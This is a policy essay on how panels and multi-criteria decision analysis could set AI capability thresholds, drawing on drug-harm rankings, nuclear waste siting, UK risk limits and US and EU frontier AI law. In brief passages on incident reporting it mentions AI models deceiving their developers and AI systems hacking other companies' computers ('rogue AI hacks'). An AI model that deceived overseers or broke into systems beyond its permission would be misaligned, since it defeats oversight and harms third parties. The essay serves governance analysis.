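Phillips (1984), in *A theory of requisite decision models*, called a model "requisite" if its form and content are sufficient to solve a particular problem, so a group doesn't have to build a complete model. In practice he looks for two signs that the group can stop: working on the model no longer gives anyone new ideas about the problem, and the person responsible no longer feels uneasy about what to do.

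One of his early clients was a manufacturer whose best-selling product had nearly killed a user. The board had spent 11 months rejecting a safer design. When it saw a decision tree, three members disputed some of the probabilities and values. The old design would be the better choice only if the board accepted all three members' changes, and no member believed all of them. The board approved the safer design at that meeting without agreeing on the numbers.

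A panel on AI thresholds could stop arguing for the same reason. In the cyber example, threshold B (the middle one) ranks first over such a wide range of weights that members don't need to agree on an exact weight.

This test has a weakness, which is that its result depends on who takes part. A group may stop feeling uneasy because it has dealt with every serious objection, or because nobody present has thought of the ones that remain. *A theory of requisite decision models* recognises this and advises including people with varied views, making use of their disagreements and having a neutral specialist run the process. When a private company chooses a product, the participants may be the people who matter. An AI threshold also affects people outside the group, so a developer should show the finished model to outside critics before deciding that it is good enough.

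Even a careful facilitator can influence the content. Phillips describes a conference on agents that make medical scans clearer, where the doctors could not agree on weights because the right weights depended on the patient. He suggested they imagine a typical patient, an idea from his work with drug regulators. The doctors tried this, then objected that the result would be useless for many real patients. They eventually described eight kinds of patient and agreed on weights for each. A panel on AI might similarly need separate weights for an attack by a lone novice and one by a well-funded team.

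### Satisfied participants and good decisions

Schilling, Oeser and Schaub (2007), in *How Effective Are Decision Analyses*, distinguish three things an evaluation can measure: the quality of the process, the quality of the model's results and the long-term consequences of the decision. They focus on the first two, including how far a group's members become aligned. Alignment is useful to a company that needs its managers to carry out a plan, but it is weak evidence that the plan is good, since a group can agree on a mistake.

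In an earlier evaluation, *Managerial Openness to Change and the Introduction of GDSS*, McCartt and Rohrbaugh (1995) surveyed people who had attended 26 decision conferences hosted by the State University of New York. To learn why some conferences seemed to succeed and others to fail, they related the benefits participants perceived to how open managers were to change. The survey can't show whether a decision conference works better than an ordinary meeting, because everyone surveyed had attended a conference.

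Neither evaluation therefore shows that conferences lead to better decisions. Researchers have long complained about the shortage of such evidence. Schilling (2007) noted in *The contribution of socio-technical decision analysis to strategy development processes* that there were few ways to test even the process empirically, and Franco and Rouwette (2011) cited calls to stop relying on anecdotes and participants' recollections. *Analysis Placebo* describes a stricter standard proposed by Robert Clemen, under which a method is "strongly effective" only if it measurably improves outcomes, for example by reducing industrial accidents. Only a controlled experiment could establish such an improvement, as INFORMS (2009) argued about the Analytic Hierarchy Process.

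| What an evaluation measures | What a good result shows | Evidence on decision conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Participants thought the meeting was worthwhile | Survey covering 26 conferences, with no ordinary meetings for comparison |
| Agreement and commitment | Members now support the same plan | Work on group alignment, and many practitioners' case studies |
| Decision quality | The decision led to better outcomes than another method would have | No controlled comparison in either evaluation |

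Such an experiment would be hard to run for catastrophic risks, because one outcome reveals little about whether a decision was good. In 2009 the European Medicines Agency had to decide whether to approve swine flu vaccines in September, before full trial results were available, or a month later. A group of its experts built a model in which earlier approval prevented about 75,000 deaths and serious illnesses on average. The agency approved the vaccines in September, and the pandemic turned out to be fairly mild. The mild outcome doesn't make the decision wrong, because a severe pandemic had been a real possibility. Similarly, a disaster, or years without one, would be weak evidence of whether an AI threshold was well placed.

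Repeatability is easier to test than correctness because the test doesn't require knowing the right answer. If equally qualified panels reach very different results from the same evidence, either at least one panel is wrong or the panels made different value judgments.

### Five rankings of drugs

In 2010, David Nutt, Leslie King and Phillips published the British study from which the Ohio panel took its criteria. Nine of the 16 criteria concern harm to the user, such as death, dependence and loss of relationships, and the other seven concern harm to others, such as crime, injury and economic cost. Panels for the European Union, Australia, New Zealand and the United States have since used much the same method. Näslund, Ott and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT*, compared the British, EU, Australian and New Zealand panels.

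| Panel and year published | Experts | Drugs | Criteria | Most harmful overall (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2010 | 15 | 20 | 16 | Alcohol (72), heroin (55), crack (54) |
| European Union, 2015 | 40 | 20 | 16 | Alcohol (72), heroin (55), crack (50) |
| Australia, 2019 | 25 | 22 | 16 | Alcohol (77), crystal methamphetamine (66), heroin (58) |
| New Zealand, 2023 | 23 | 23 | 17 | Alcohol, methamphetamine, synthetic cannabinoids |
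| United States, 2026 | 17 | 19 | 18 | Fentanyl (90), methamphetamine (84), crack (83) |

For the drugs they had in common, the American scores correlated at 0.87 with the British scores, 0.85 with the European, 0.89 with the Australian and 0.72 with the New Zealand. Hallucinogens such as LSD and magic mushrooms came at or near the bottom in every ranking. Alcohol came first in four of the rankings but fifth in the American one, with 73 points.

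Alcohol's lead doesn't depend on the exact weights. *The Australian drug harms ranking study* (Bonomo, Norman and colleagues, 2019) gave alcohol 36 points for harm to users and 41 for harm to others, while fentanyls got 50 and 1. The weights on harm to others would have to fall by about two thirds, relative to those on harm to users, before any drug overtook alcohol.

### How independent were the panels?

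Broman considers the high correlations evidence that the findings are valid, but they would be stronger evidence if the panels had been independent. Näslund and colleagues point out that one senior author took part in all the British, European, Australian and New Zealand studies, which probably made the results more consistent. Nutt was one of three facilitators in Australia, along with the decision analysts Patrick Sharry and Paul Gordon, and all three co-wrote *The New Zealand drug harms ranking study* (Crossin, Cleland and colleagues, 2023). The American panel did not include Nutt, but Phillips, who co-wrote the British and European studies, ran it.

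The panels also shared much of the model, since the Australian panel adopted the British criteria and started from the British list of drugs. If a set of criteria overstates some kind of harm, every panel that uses those criteria will tend to make the same mistake. By 2019, drug experts had probably also heard that alcohol had ranked first before.

Changing the method made a large difference to the results, even with the same lead researcher. In a British study Nutt published in 2007, experts used nine categories of harm and ranked alcohol fifth. *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* explains that the 2010 study introduced expert weights and a new list of criteria, and alcohol then ranked first. The new method may well be better, since the older one treated all harms as equally important. But agreement among the later panels can't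 show that, because they all used the new method.

*Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics* reports a German survey that offers a more independent check. In it, 101 addiction doctors scored substances on five kinds of harm, and 36 doctors then estimated the weights. Crack, methamphetamine and heroin came top, and alcohol came fourth. Massey University's *A new index challenges common beliefs about drug use and harm* put alcohol sixth in New Zealand, though that index measures risk to an individual, not total harm to society. The placing of heroin and strong stimulants near the top seems robust, but alcohol's first place is less so.

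### Prevalence, the law and the Caulkins critique

Jonathan Caulkins, Peter Reuter and Carolyn Coulson attacked the whole approach in a 2011 article, calling it a "false promise from false premises" in the title. One of their objections, according to Bonomo and colleagues, was that the rankings did not properly account for how many people use each drug. A very dangerous drug that few people use may do less total harm than a milder one that millions take.

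The Australian team responded by multiplying each drug's scores for harm to users by its prevalence. Alcohol stayed first, but cannabis moved from 13th to fourth and fentanyls, which few Australians used, fell from fourth to 17th. This answers the objection by adding another ranking, for a different question. It also shows that "how harmful is this drug?" is too vague to put to a panel.

The panels did interpret it differently. For its main ranking, Australia's panel considered harm to an average user, regardless of prevalence, but counted the total harm to others. Crossin says in *A drug harms ranking study for Aotearoa New Zealand* that the panel there also judged harm per typical user. In Ohio, some members wanted to score severity and prevalence separately. Phillips told them that earlier panels had taken both into account, and the group combined them. The high correlation between the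 American and Australian scores is surprising if the two panels followed different instructions. Perhaps the American experts applied the instruction only loosely, since they put fentanyl first even though far more Americans drink alcohol.

The scores also count harm caused by the law. The criteria include imprisonment and job loss, so a ban can raise a drug's score, and a government could then cite that score to justify the ban. Crossin attributes much of the harm from cannabis in New Zealand to current policy. Bonomo and colleagues accept the point but kept the criteria to compare countries. Even a perfect ranking of harm would not settle which drugs to ban, because that depends on how much harm a ban would prevent and cause.

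AI thresholds have the opposite problem. A model with good safeguards causes little harm, so a panel that scored its current harm might conclude that the safeguards are unnecessary. The panel should score what the model could do without safeguards, then estimate separately how much the safeguards help.

### Are e-cigarettes 95% less harmful?

Nutt, Phillips and colleagues ran another conference on products that contain nicotine and published the results in 2014. About a dozen experts scored 12 products on 14 criteria. Cigarettes scored about 100 for overall harm and e-cigarettes about 4. The following year, a review by Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, drew partly on the conference and concluded that e-cigarettes were around 95% less harmful than smoking. That figure became one of the best-known claims in the debate about vaping.

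*The Lancet* objected in an editorial that such an important claim rested on the opinions of a small group with almost no evidence about harm. The group had acknowledged that it lacked hard evidence for most products on most criteria and had used no formal rule to choose its members. Critics also pointed out that some members had financial links, disclosed in the paper, to companies that sold e-cigarettes or products to help smokers quit. Defenders replied that the estimate fitted the known chemistry, because e-cigarette vapour lacks many of the toxic substances in smoke and contains others at much lower levels.

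The defenders had a good case that vaping was much safer than smoking, but the conference added little to it and made the conclusion look more exact than the evidence allowed. The "95%" came from a weighted total of 14 kinds of harm, including harm to other people, though it sounds like a measurement of disease or death. A different panel with the same view of the chemistry could have produced a different percentage by giving dependence more weight.

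The American drug panel produced a very different figure, scoring e-cigarettes at 25 and tobacco at 35, which makes e-cigarettes only 29% less harmful. The comparison is rough because the two panels used different criteria and met about a decade apart, and e-cigarettes changed in between. But both panels ranked cigarettes as more harmful, so a policymaker who looked only at the ranking would not have noticed how much their scores differed.

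### Similar rankings, different cut-offs

A correlation measures whether two panels' scores rise and fall together, so it can be high even when one panel consistently scores higher than the other. Suppose one panel scores four AI models at 20, 40, 60 and 80 for danger, and another scores them at 10, 20, 30 and 40. The correlation is 1, but if strict safeguards start at 50, the first panel would apply them to two models and the second to none.

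Heroin's score also varied, from 55 in both Britain and Europe to 58 in Australia and 82 in the United States. A law that imposed its strictest controls on drugs scoring 60 or more would have covered heroin using the American panel's score but not the other three.

Agreement can also be poorest where the cut-off lies. The Australian and American panels had the same top four among the drugs they both scored:

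| Drug | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 77 | 73 |
| Methamphetamine | 66 | 84 |
| Heroin | 58 | 82 |
| Fentanyl | 51 | 90 |

Across all the drugs they shared, the correlation was 0.89, but for these four it is −0.92. Four drugs are too few for a reliable estimate, and fentanyl really was doing more damage in the United States. But the high overall figure comes largely from easy comparisons, such as heroin against magic mushrooms. Two AI panels would no doubt agree that a frontier model is more dangerous than a spelling checker, but a threshold has to separate models that are much closer in how dangerous they are.

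Scores also depend on which drugs are being compared, because each panel gave 100 to the worst drug on its own list. If heroin has 100 for deaths from a single use and the panel adds a drug that is four times as deadly, heroin's score drops to 25 although it is no safer. More capable AI models arrive every few months, so older models would gradually fall below a cut-off on such a scale and lose their safeguards. The radioactive waste committee used fixed scales, with written descriptions of the top, middle and bottom levels, and a developer should do the same.

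### A two-panel test for AI

The drug panels can't show how much of the variation came from the panels themselves, because they judged different countries in different years. A developer could find out by asking two panels to set the same threshold at the same time, as researchers did with the dental teachers who set examination pass marks.

It could recruit 20 experts and randomly split those in each specialism between two panels of ten. Recruitment may be the hardest part, since finding 20 experts would take about 53 invitations at the Ohio organisers' acceptance rate and about 96 at the rate in SaferAI's larger cyber study. Somebody other than the developer should choose the pool of experts, given what happened over nicotine.

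Both panels would receive the same evidence, safeguards, candidate thresholds and fixed scales. Each would have its own facilitator, and nobody would learn the other panel's results until both had finished. Members would record private estimates and weights before the discussion, so that the developer could see whether the panels already differed or came to differ during it. The developer should announce in advance how large a difference would count as a failure and how it would respond. For a catastrophic risk, it might adopt the earlier of the two thresholds until further work had explained the difference.

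If the panels disagree, the developer can swap their inputs to find out why. Suppose the panels compare three cyber thresholds, A (early), B (middle) and C (late). Panel 1 gives harm prevented a weight of 0.5 and estimates that B provides 70% of A's extra protection over C. Panel 2 gives that criterion a weight of 0.6 and estimates 40%. They agree on everything else.

| Estimate from | Weights from | A | B | C |
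|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | Panel 1 | 57.5 | **69.3** | 37.5 |
| Panel 1 | Panel 2 | 66.0 | **69.4** | 30.0 |
| Panel 2 | Panel 1 | **57.5** | 54.3 | 37.5 |
| Panel 2 | Panel 2 | **66.0** | 51.4 | 30.0 |

The winner depends on the estimate and not on the weights, so the panels disagree about facts. The developer could bring in more cyber experts or run an experiment on how much protection B offers. If the winner had depended on the weights, the developer would have had to say whose values it was adopting.

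Comparing two panels can reveal instability more easily than it can rule it out. If 60% of all the panels a developer might convene would choose B and 40% would choose A, two panels would make the same choice 52% of the time, even though the result depends heavily on who takes part. With six pairs of panels, each facing a similarly uncertain choice, the panels in every pair would agree with each other only about 2% of the time. Several developers could therefore learn much more by running the test on their own thresholds and publishing all the results, including the failures.

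Both panels could also agree because they had read the same misleading evidence. A third panel could check for this by gathering its own evidence before setting the threshold.

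## Does a formal process make thresholds more accountable?

A developer is accountable for a threshold if it publishes its reasons, a named person answers for the decision, outsiders can check it, and breaking the policy has consequences. Two panels could agree on a threshold even if none of these conditions held. An MCDA record would contain the options, criteria, scores, weights and sensitivity tests behind a choice. It would give outsiders much better reasons than developers publish now. They could check the reasoning but not the capability test results, and the record can't impose consequences.

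### What the law requires

California passed the first American law on frontier safety policies, SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Such a company must publish and follow a policy that describes how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds". If it changes the policy materially, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

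The law does not explicitly require companies to justify their original thresholds. A company that raised its AI research threshold from a doubling of progress to a tripling would have to explain why, but one that started at a tripling would only have to describe its approach. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must generally describe and justify what they remove and keep the full text for five years.

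The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies much of California's SB 53 but requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds. Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new state office will have the power to make rules. The office might eventually specify how much detail is enough. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

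Legislators in California and New York considered mandatory outside audits and dropped them. The California Assembly's *SB 53*, an official analysis of the bill, explains that the bill's sponsors removed the audits, which would have started in 2030, to address opponents' concerns. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final New York law also lacks the whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts. California kept such protections for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may be the only people able to tell that a published account of a threshold is misleading.

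The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with binding duties under the AI Act, requires more reasoning. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. For each major risk, a developer that signs the Code normally defines tiers based on what models can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the current model's level. The developer must justify how these tiers keep the risk acceptable, include a safety margin, and proceed with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must also tell the EU's AI Office which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement.

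CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers. But developers still choose how much risk is acceptable, and they may estimate risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical". The AI Office receives their policies unredacted, so it is better placed than the public to question them.

None of these rules makes it easy for the public to find out who chose a threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) quotes the Code's requirement that developers assign and document responsibility for risk at every level of the organisation. New York will require the names of three contacts and some large owners, but not the name of the person who set the thresholds.

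The American penalties are small. Only California's Attorney General can sue under the state's law, and can recover up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. New York allows $3 million for repeat violations. Some serious events also fall outside the laws, largely because of the definition of a critical safety incident. It covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic damage and some cases where a model deceives its developer, so an AI system could break into another company's computers without triggering a report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack.

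### Which duties could an MCDA record meet?

| Duty | Where it applies | What an MCDA record would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Describe how the company defines thresholds | California, New York | Nearly everything needed |
| Justify a material change | California, New York | The estimate or weight that changed, and its effect on the result |
| Justify why the risk is acceptable | EU Code | Reasons for preferring one threshold to another, but no proof that its risk is acceptable |
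| Include a safety margin | EU Code | A test of how wrong an estimate can be before the choice changes |
| Use measurable tiers | EU Code | A reason to prefer measurable thresholds, but no measurements |
| Report incidents | California, New York, EU Code | Nothing |

A record would help most when a developer has to justify changing a threshold. In the cyber example, a developer that moved from the middle threshold (B) to the early one (A) could show that experts had lowered their estimate of the protection B provides. If it moved to the late one (C) without changing any estimate or weight, readers would know that the published analysis didn't support the move.

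The hardest requirement is showing that a risk is acceptable, because even the best threshold on a list may be too dangerous. A developer would still need to set a separate limit on risk and argue that the threshold and its safeguards keep the risk below that limit.

A safety margin also needs evidence from outside the decision model. Suppose a developer decides that strict safeguards are necessary once an AI model can actually solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Its testers think their tests may miss up to ten percentage points of a model's ability, and that better tools could add another five after release. The safeguards should then start at a measured score of 35%. A panel could help choose the 50%, but the 15-point margin has to come from experience with earlier tests.

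### America's nuclear waste sites

In 1986 the US government published a formal analysis of possible sites for a nuclear waste repository and then departed from it. The law required the Department of Energy to recommend three sites for detailed study, which could cost up to $1 billion per site. Critics had attacked the department's earlier, simpler rankings, so it commissioned a multi-attribute utility analysis, a form of MCDA that accounts for uncertainty. *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites for the Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (Merkhofer and Keeney, 1987) describes the work. Technical specialists estimated how each site would perform, and the department's own managers supplied the value judgements.

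| Site | Rock | Rank in the analysis | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Volcanic tuff | 1 | Yes |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | Salt | 2 | No |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | Salt | 3 | Yes |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | Salt | 4 | No |
| Hanford, Washington | Basalt | 5 | Yes |

The department argued that the three sites should include different kinds of rock, so that one geological problem would not rule out all of them. The concern was sensible, and the analysis had missed it by scoring each site separately. But outsiders could use the ranking to test the explanation. Two of the top three sites were in salt, so replacing one of them with Hanford did add variety. This does not by itself explain why the department dropped the second-ranked salt site and kept the third-ranked one. Opponents of the Hanford site could also point out that the government's own analysis had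 ranked it last.

*An Analysis of the Portfolio of Sites to Characterize for Selecting a Nuclear Repository* (Keeney, 1987) went further by comparing sets of sites instead of individual ones. It found that studying three sites at once had significant disadvantages over studying them in sequence. Keeney had worked on the original analysis, but outside analysts could have used the published figures in the same way.

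Publishing the analysis gave it no authority over the decision. In December 1987, Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain, the top-ranked site. Many Nevadans believed Congress chose it because their state had little political power. The ranking could show that the choice was defensible, but not why legislators made it.

An AI developer could learn from this by publishing the panel's result and the executives' decision as separate documents. Executives may have good reasons to depart from the model, such as a consideration the panel left out. They should state those reasons and, where possible, add the missing consideration to the model to see whether it changes the result.

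### Britain's radioactive waste committee

The British government created the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management in 2003 to revive a stalled policy, and asked it for recommendations that would protect people and the environment and inspire public confidence. In *Nuclear Risk Management on Stage*, Morton, Airoldi and Phillips (2009) describe how the committee combined MCDA with public engagement. They had worked on the analysis, so their favourable view warrants some caution, but they also drew on committee documents and interviews with members.

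Outsiders could follow much more of this decision than of the American one. The committee consulted citizens' panels and people living near nuclear sites, held meetings in public and published its working papers. A reader could see which options the committee had dropped, how specialists had scored the rest and whether other groups' weights would have changed the result. The members also compared the options without the model and again preferred deep disposal. This check was useful but not independent, because the same people had already seen the model's results.

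The openness also exposed disagreement. In 2005, one member resigned and another was dismissed after both had criticised how the committee used scientific expertise. Readers could therefore weigh the committee's conclusions against objections from former members.

In 2006 the committee recommended deep disposal, with safe storage in the meantime and a search for communities willing to host the site. Morton and colleagues report that the recommendations were remarkably well received. The government accepted most of them. It is hard to say how much MCDA contributed, because the committee was doing so much else to win trust. Agreement on the method of disposal didn't settle where to put the waste. In 2013 Cumbria County Council voted to withdraw from the search for a site in its area.

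### Can numbers disguise a political choice?

Threshold B's score of 69.25 depends on somebody's judgement that keeping beneficial use is worth 60% as much as preventing harm. Because the score looks like a measurement, readers may defer to it without noticing that judgement, much as many people thought the claim that e-cigarettes are 95% less harmful than smoking was a laboratory result.

A company that picks B in an ordinary meeting, without scoring the options, still decides how much harm to accept for the sake of beneficial use, and outsiders are less likely to notice. Instead of leaving out the numbers, the company would do better to explain its judgement next to the score: "We chose B, which gives up 30% of the extra protection that A offers, because A would block much more legitimate work." It should also publish the whole table in a form that lets readers try their own weights.

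A formal process mainly helps readers who have the time and skill to use it. A government agency, a newspaper or a rival laboratory could use it on behalf of everyone else. A summary that gives only the winning score would deserve criticism.

### Choosing the panel, criteria and weights

A company that controls the analysis can often get the answer it wants without falsifying anything. In the AI research example, a factor of two wins with 54.5 points against 50 for each of the others. Suppose the company prefers a factor of five and adds a criterion called "cost of compliance". The cost comes entirely from delays the panel has already counted, so the options get the same scores as they did on delay. The new criterion has only 20 swing points, against 100 for warning time, but that is enough to make a factor of five win by 54.5 to 53.2. The safeguards would then start with no warning time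 because the company had counted delay twice.

A company can also influence the result by choosing the members, even if every member is honest and well qualified. Suppose it uses the median of five members' weights on warning time, which are 0.35, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.65. The median is 0.5, and a factor of two wins. If the company replaces the member whose weight is 0.65 with someone whose weight is 0.4, the median falls to 0.45 and a factor of five wins.

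A company could also convene several panels in private and publish only the result it likes. If 40% of possible panels would choose the threshold it wants, there is a 78% chance that at least one of three panels will do so.

Registering a plan in advance would prevent much of this. The developer would deposit a dated plan with a regulator or another outside body before seeing any scores or weights. The plan would list every panel the developer intends to convene, the candidate thresholds, the criteria and their scales, and the rule for combining judgements. The developer could change the plan later, but everyone would see the change. A developer that could guess the results could still design a favourable plan, so an outside body should also review the criteria and choose the panel.

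Finding independent panel members may be difficult. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, lists 13 writers and five advisers. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California agency that receives incident reports, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. All three finished their work on the report before they moved, and nothing suggests that the moves influenced it. But experts who might work for a developer next year have some reason not to offend it. A panel should disclose such links, including recent job offers, and most of its members should have none.

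Published dissent is another protection, and MCDA makes dissent more precise. A member who objects to threshold B could write that it provides only 40% of A's extra protection over C, not 70%, and that this difference is enough to give A the highest score. Outsiders can then investigate that figure, whereas they would have little to check if the member wrote only that the threshold is "too weak".

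### The incentive not to declare

A carefully chosen threshold does little good if the company avoids admitting that a model has crossed it. According to GovAI, Anthropic acknowledged this problem when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, arguing that its old thresholds created a perverse incentive because crossing them would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Suppose declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would cost a company $50 million in delays and lost sales. If the fine for hiding the crossing is $1 million, the company saves $49 million by hiding it, even if it is certain to be caught, ignoring the damage to its reputation. If the chance of detection is one in five, the fine must exceed $250 million to make declaring cheaper than hiding. Fines under the EU's AI Act are closer to that size. For developers of general-purpose models, they can reach 3% of worldwide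 turnover, or $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion.

MCDA does not remove the company's incentive to conceal a crossing, and a precise threshold may give it a target to stay just under. But a panel can account for concealment when it compares safeguards. Suppose a strict package would prevent 100 units of harm if the company declared the crossing, and a milder package would prevent 70. If the company would declare half of the crossings under the strict package and 90% under the milder one, the expected benefits are 50 and 63 units, so the milder package protects people better. Several small steps may work better than one expensive one for the same reason.

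Anthropic reduced the consequences of declaring a threshold met. Under the February policy, a model that crossed the threshold for AI research committed the company to pursue goals from a public roadmap, which it described as "no hard commitments". In November it declared that threshold met. One case can't prove that the lighter consequences made the company more candid, and OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level even though the consequences were heavy. Easier declarations are also not worth having if the safeguards become too weak to matter. GovAI worries that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

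A better solution is for someone other than the company to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. GovAI points out that Anthropic still judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The February version required independent review of Anthropic's risk reports only in narrow circumstances, including when a report on a "highly capable" model was significantly redacted. Anthropic argued that no well-established organisations existed to do broader reviews. Singer and colleagues also conclude that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Until one exists, a "cannot rule out" rule would at least make ambiguous results count against the company.

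### Who should supply the weights?

The largest published survey on this subject found very little support for letting companies decide alone. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts in autumn 2024. The 166 who took part rated their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds? | Average agreement |
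|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement favouring company control was the least popular of the 98. The most popular, with a score of 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, followed by the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). Participants also wanted thresholds to be justified (1.42), but there was no consensus on how. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all scored about 0.6 as ways of setting risk thresholds. For checking whether a model has crossed a threshold, accredited third parties (1.28) were more popular than government bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves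 (0.79).

These are opinions about governance, and they don't show that panels would set better thresholds. Most invitations went to members of an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and only about 127 people answered the questions in the table. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have implied that thresholds were desirable. Private-sector respondents were less keen on telling an independent public body when a model crossed a capability threshold (0.5, against 1.33 for everyone else).

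An accompanying public consultation had 45 participants, three of whom had also taken the survey. Anyone who found the consultation online could take part, so its results are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. Twelve participants stressed expert assessment as a way of setting thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation.

The experts were less enthusiastic about input from the public (0.66) than from academics (1.43) or civil society (1.28). Some argued that most people lack the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason not to ask the public how far a model would help a hacker, but a much weaker reason to exclude them from weighting the criteria. Once specialists have estimated that a threshold gives 12 months of warning and causes 20 weeks of delay, a nurse or a shopkeeper can judge which matters more. The British waste committee divided the work this way.

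Regulators also have a claim to supply the weights. Unlike a panel appointed by a company, they answer to elected governments. They can require evidence and apply the same weights to every developer, so a careful company doesn't lose customers to a careless one. But they may grow too close to the industry or lack staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the European Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

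A regulator could reasonably set the limit on acceptable risk and convene a mixed panel to weight the criteria. Independent specialists would estimate the facts, and the company would propose thresholds and explain any departure from the panel's result. The survey only partly supports this division of roles. Participants liked mixed panels but were neutral about governments setting outer bounds and companies choosing thresholds within them.

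California could soon try part of this on a decision with far less at stake than one about biological weapons. By 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model, which currently depends on the 10<sup>26</sup> figure. SB 53 requires the department to consider consistency with other standards, the views of interested groups, simplicity, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. The law doesn't assign weights to these considerations, so the department could ask a mixed panel to set them, then publish the scores of several possible definitions.

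## Would another method set better thresholds?

Several other methods handle parts of threshold-setting better than MCDA. A risk model can connect a threshold to expected harm, and a cost-benefit analysis can show whether safeguards are worth having at all. But someone still has to decide how much harm is acceptable, and in the most detailed attempt to derive AI thresholds from expected harm, the cyber threshold was ultimately defended on other grounds.

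### Starting from a limit on risk

A company could derive its capability thresholds from a limit on acceptable risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that the company set this limit, model how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, and find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. The company would then rely mainly on that capability threshold for its decisions.

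In the earlier invented example, ten groups a year attempt a biological attack, and the expected toll without AI is 100 deaths. If AI may add at most 20 expected deaths a year, a model may raise each attempt's chance of success by no more than a fifth. If only one group a year makes an attempt, the same limit allows the chance to triple. The capability threshold therefore depends heavily on a guess about how many groups will attempt an attack.

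The approach still has two advantages over comparing thresholds by MCDA. A company can use the same unit for cyber and biological risks, so it doesn't accidentally tolerate far more harm from one than from the other. The company also commits itself before it knows how risky a particular model is. OpenAI has only part of this approach in place. Stelling and colleagues found that it defines severe harm but does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition.

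Koessler and colleagues think current risk estimates are too unreliable to determine a threshold, so they would use a risk limit as one consideration among several. They also worry that a company would produce low estimates to stay under its limit. Having different people estimate each step of an attack makes the total harder to manipulate.

The limit also needs a baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for new weapons compares it with the best AI of 2023. Ziosi and colleagues describe such inconsistency as a problem across the industry. Comparing each model with its predecessor would be worse, because small increases in risk would compound. If every release could add 10% to the risk, ten releases could multiply it by about 2.6.

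### Britain's tolerable-risk figures

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has used explicit risk limits for decades. It first set out its approach in 1988, after Sir Frank Layfield recommended that it do so following his inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* divides risk into three regions. The British nuclear limits of one in 10,000 and one in a million mark the borders between them. In the middle region, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

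AI developers could copy the three regions, but not the numbers. A one-in-a-million annual risk of death is small for a person who lives near a power station, but if a technology imposed it on all eight billion people, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year.

Limits on large accidents are a closer fit for AI, but they vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. A developer that borrowed a limit from another industry could therefore choose between figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

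HSE's procedure for limiting workers' exposure to toxic substances may be a better model for AI thresholds than its figures. HSE's 2001 *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* describes two committees. A scientific committee first looked for a level of exposure with minimal risk to health, and recommended that level if it found one. If it could not, as with many substances that cause cancer, a second committee weighed the danger against the cost and effort of reducing exposure. Employers and employees had representatives on both committees, and the public could comment before the limit took effect. AI thresholds mostly resemble the second case, because nobody has identified a level of dangerous ability that is both useful and free of risk.

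### The harmonised thresholds

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common thresholds for all developers. They applied their expected-harm formula to ten kinds of cyberattack. In their phishing estimate, AI adds 20% to a baseline of 80 million attempts a year, 12% of the added attempts succeed, and each success costs $10,000. This comes to $19.2 billion a year. The total for all ten kinds is $67.9 billion if the public has access to a model as capable as Anthropic's April 2026 model, Mythos Preview.

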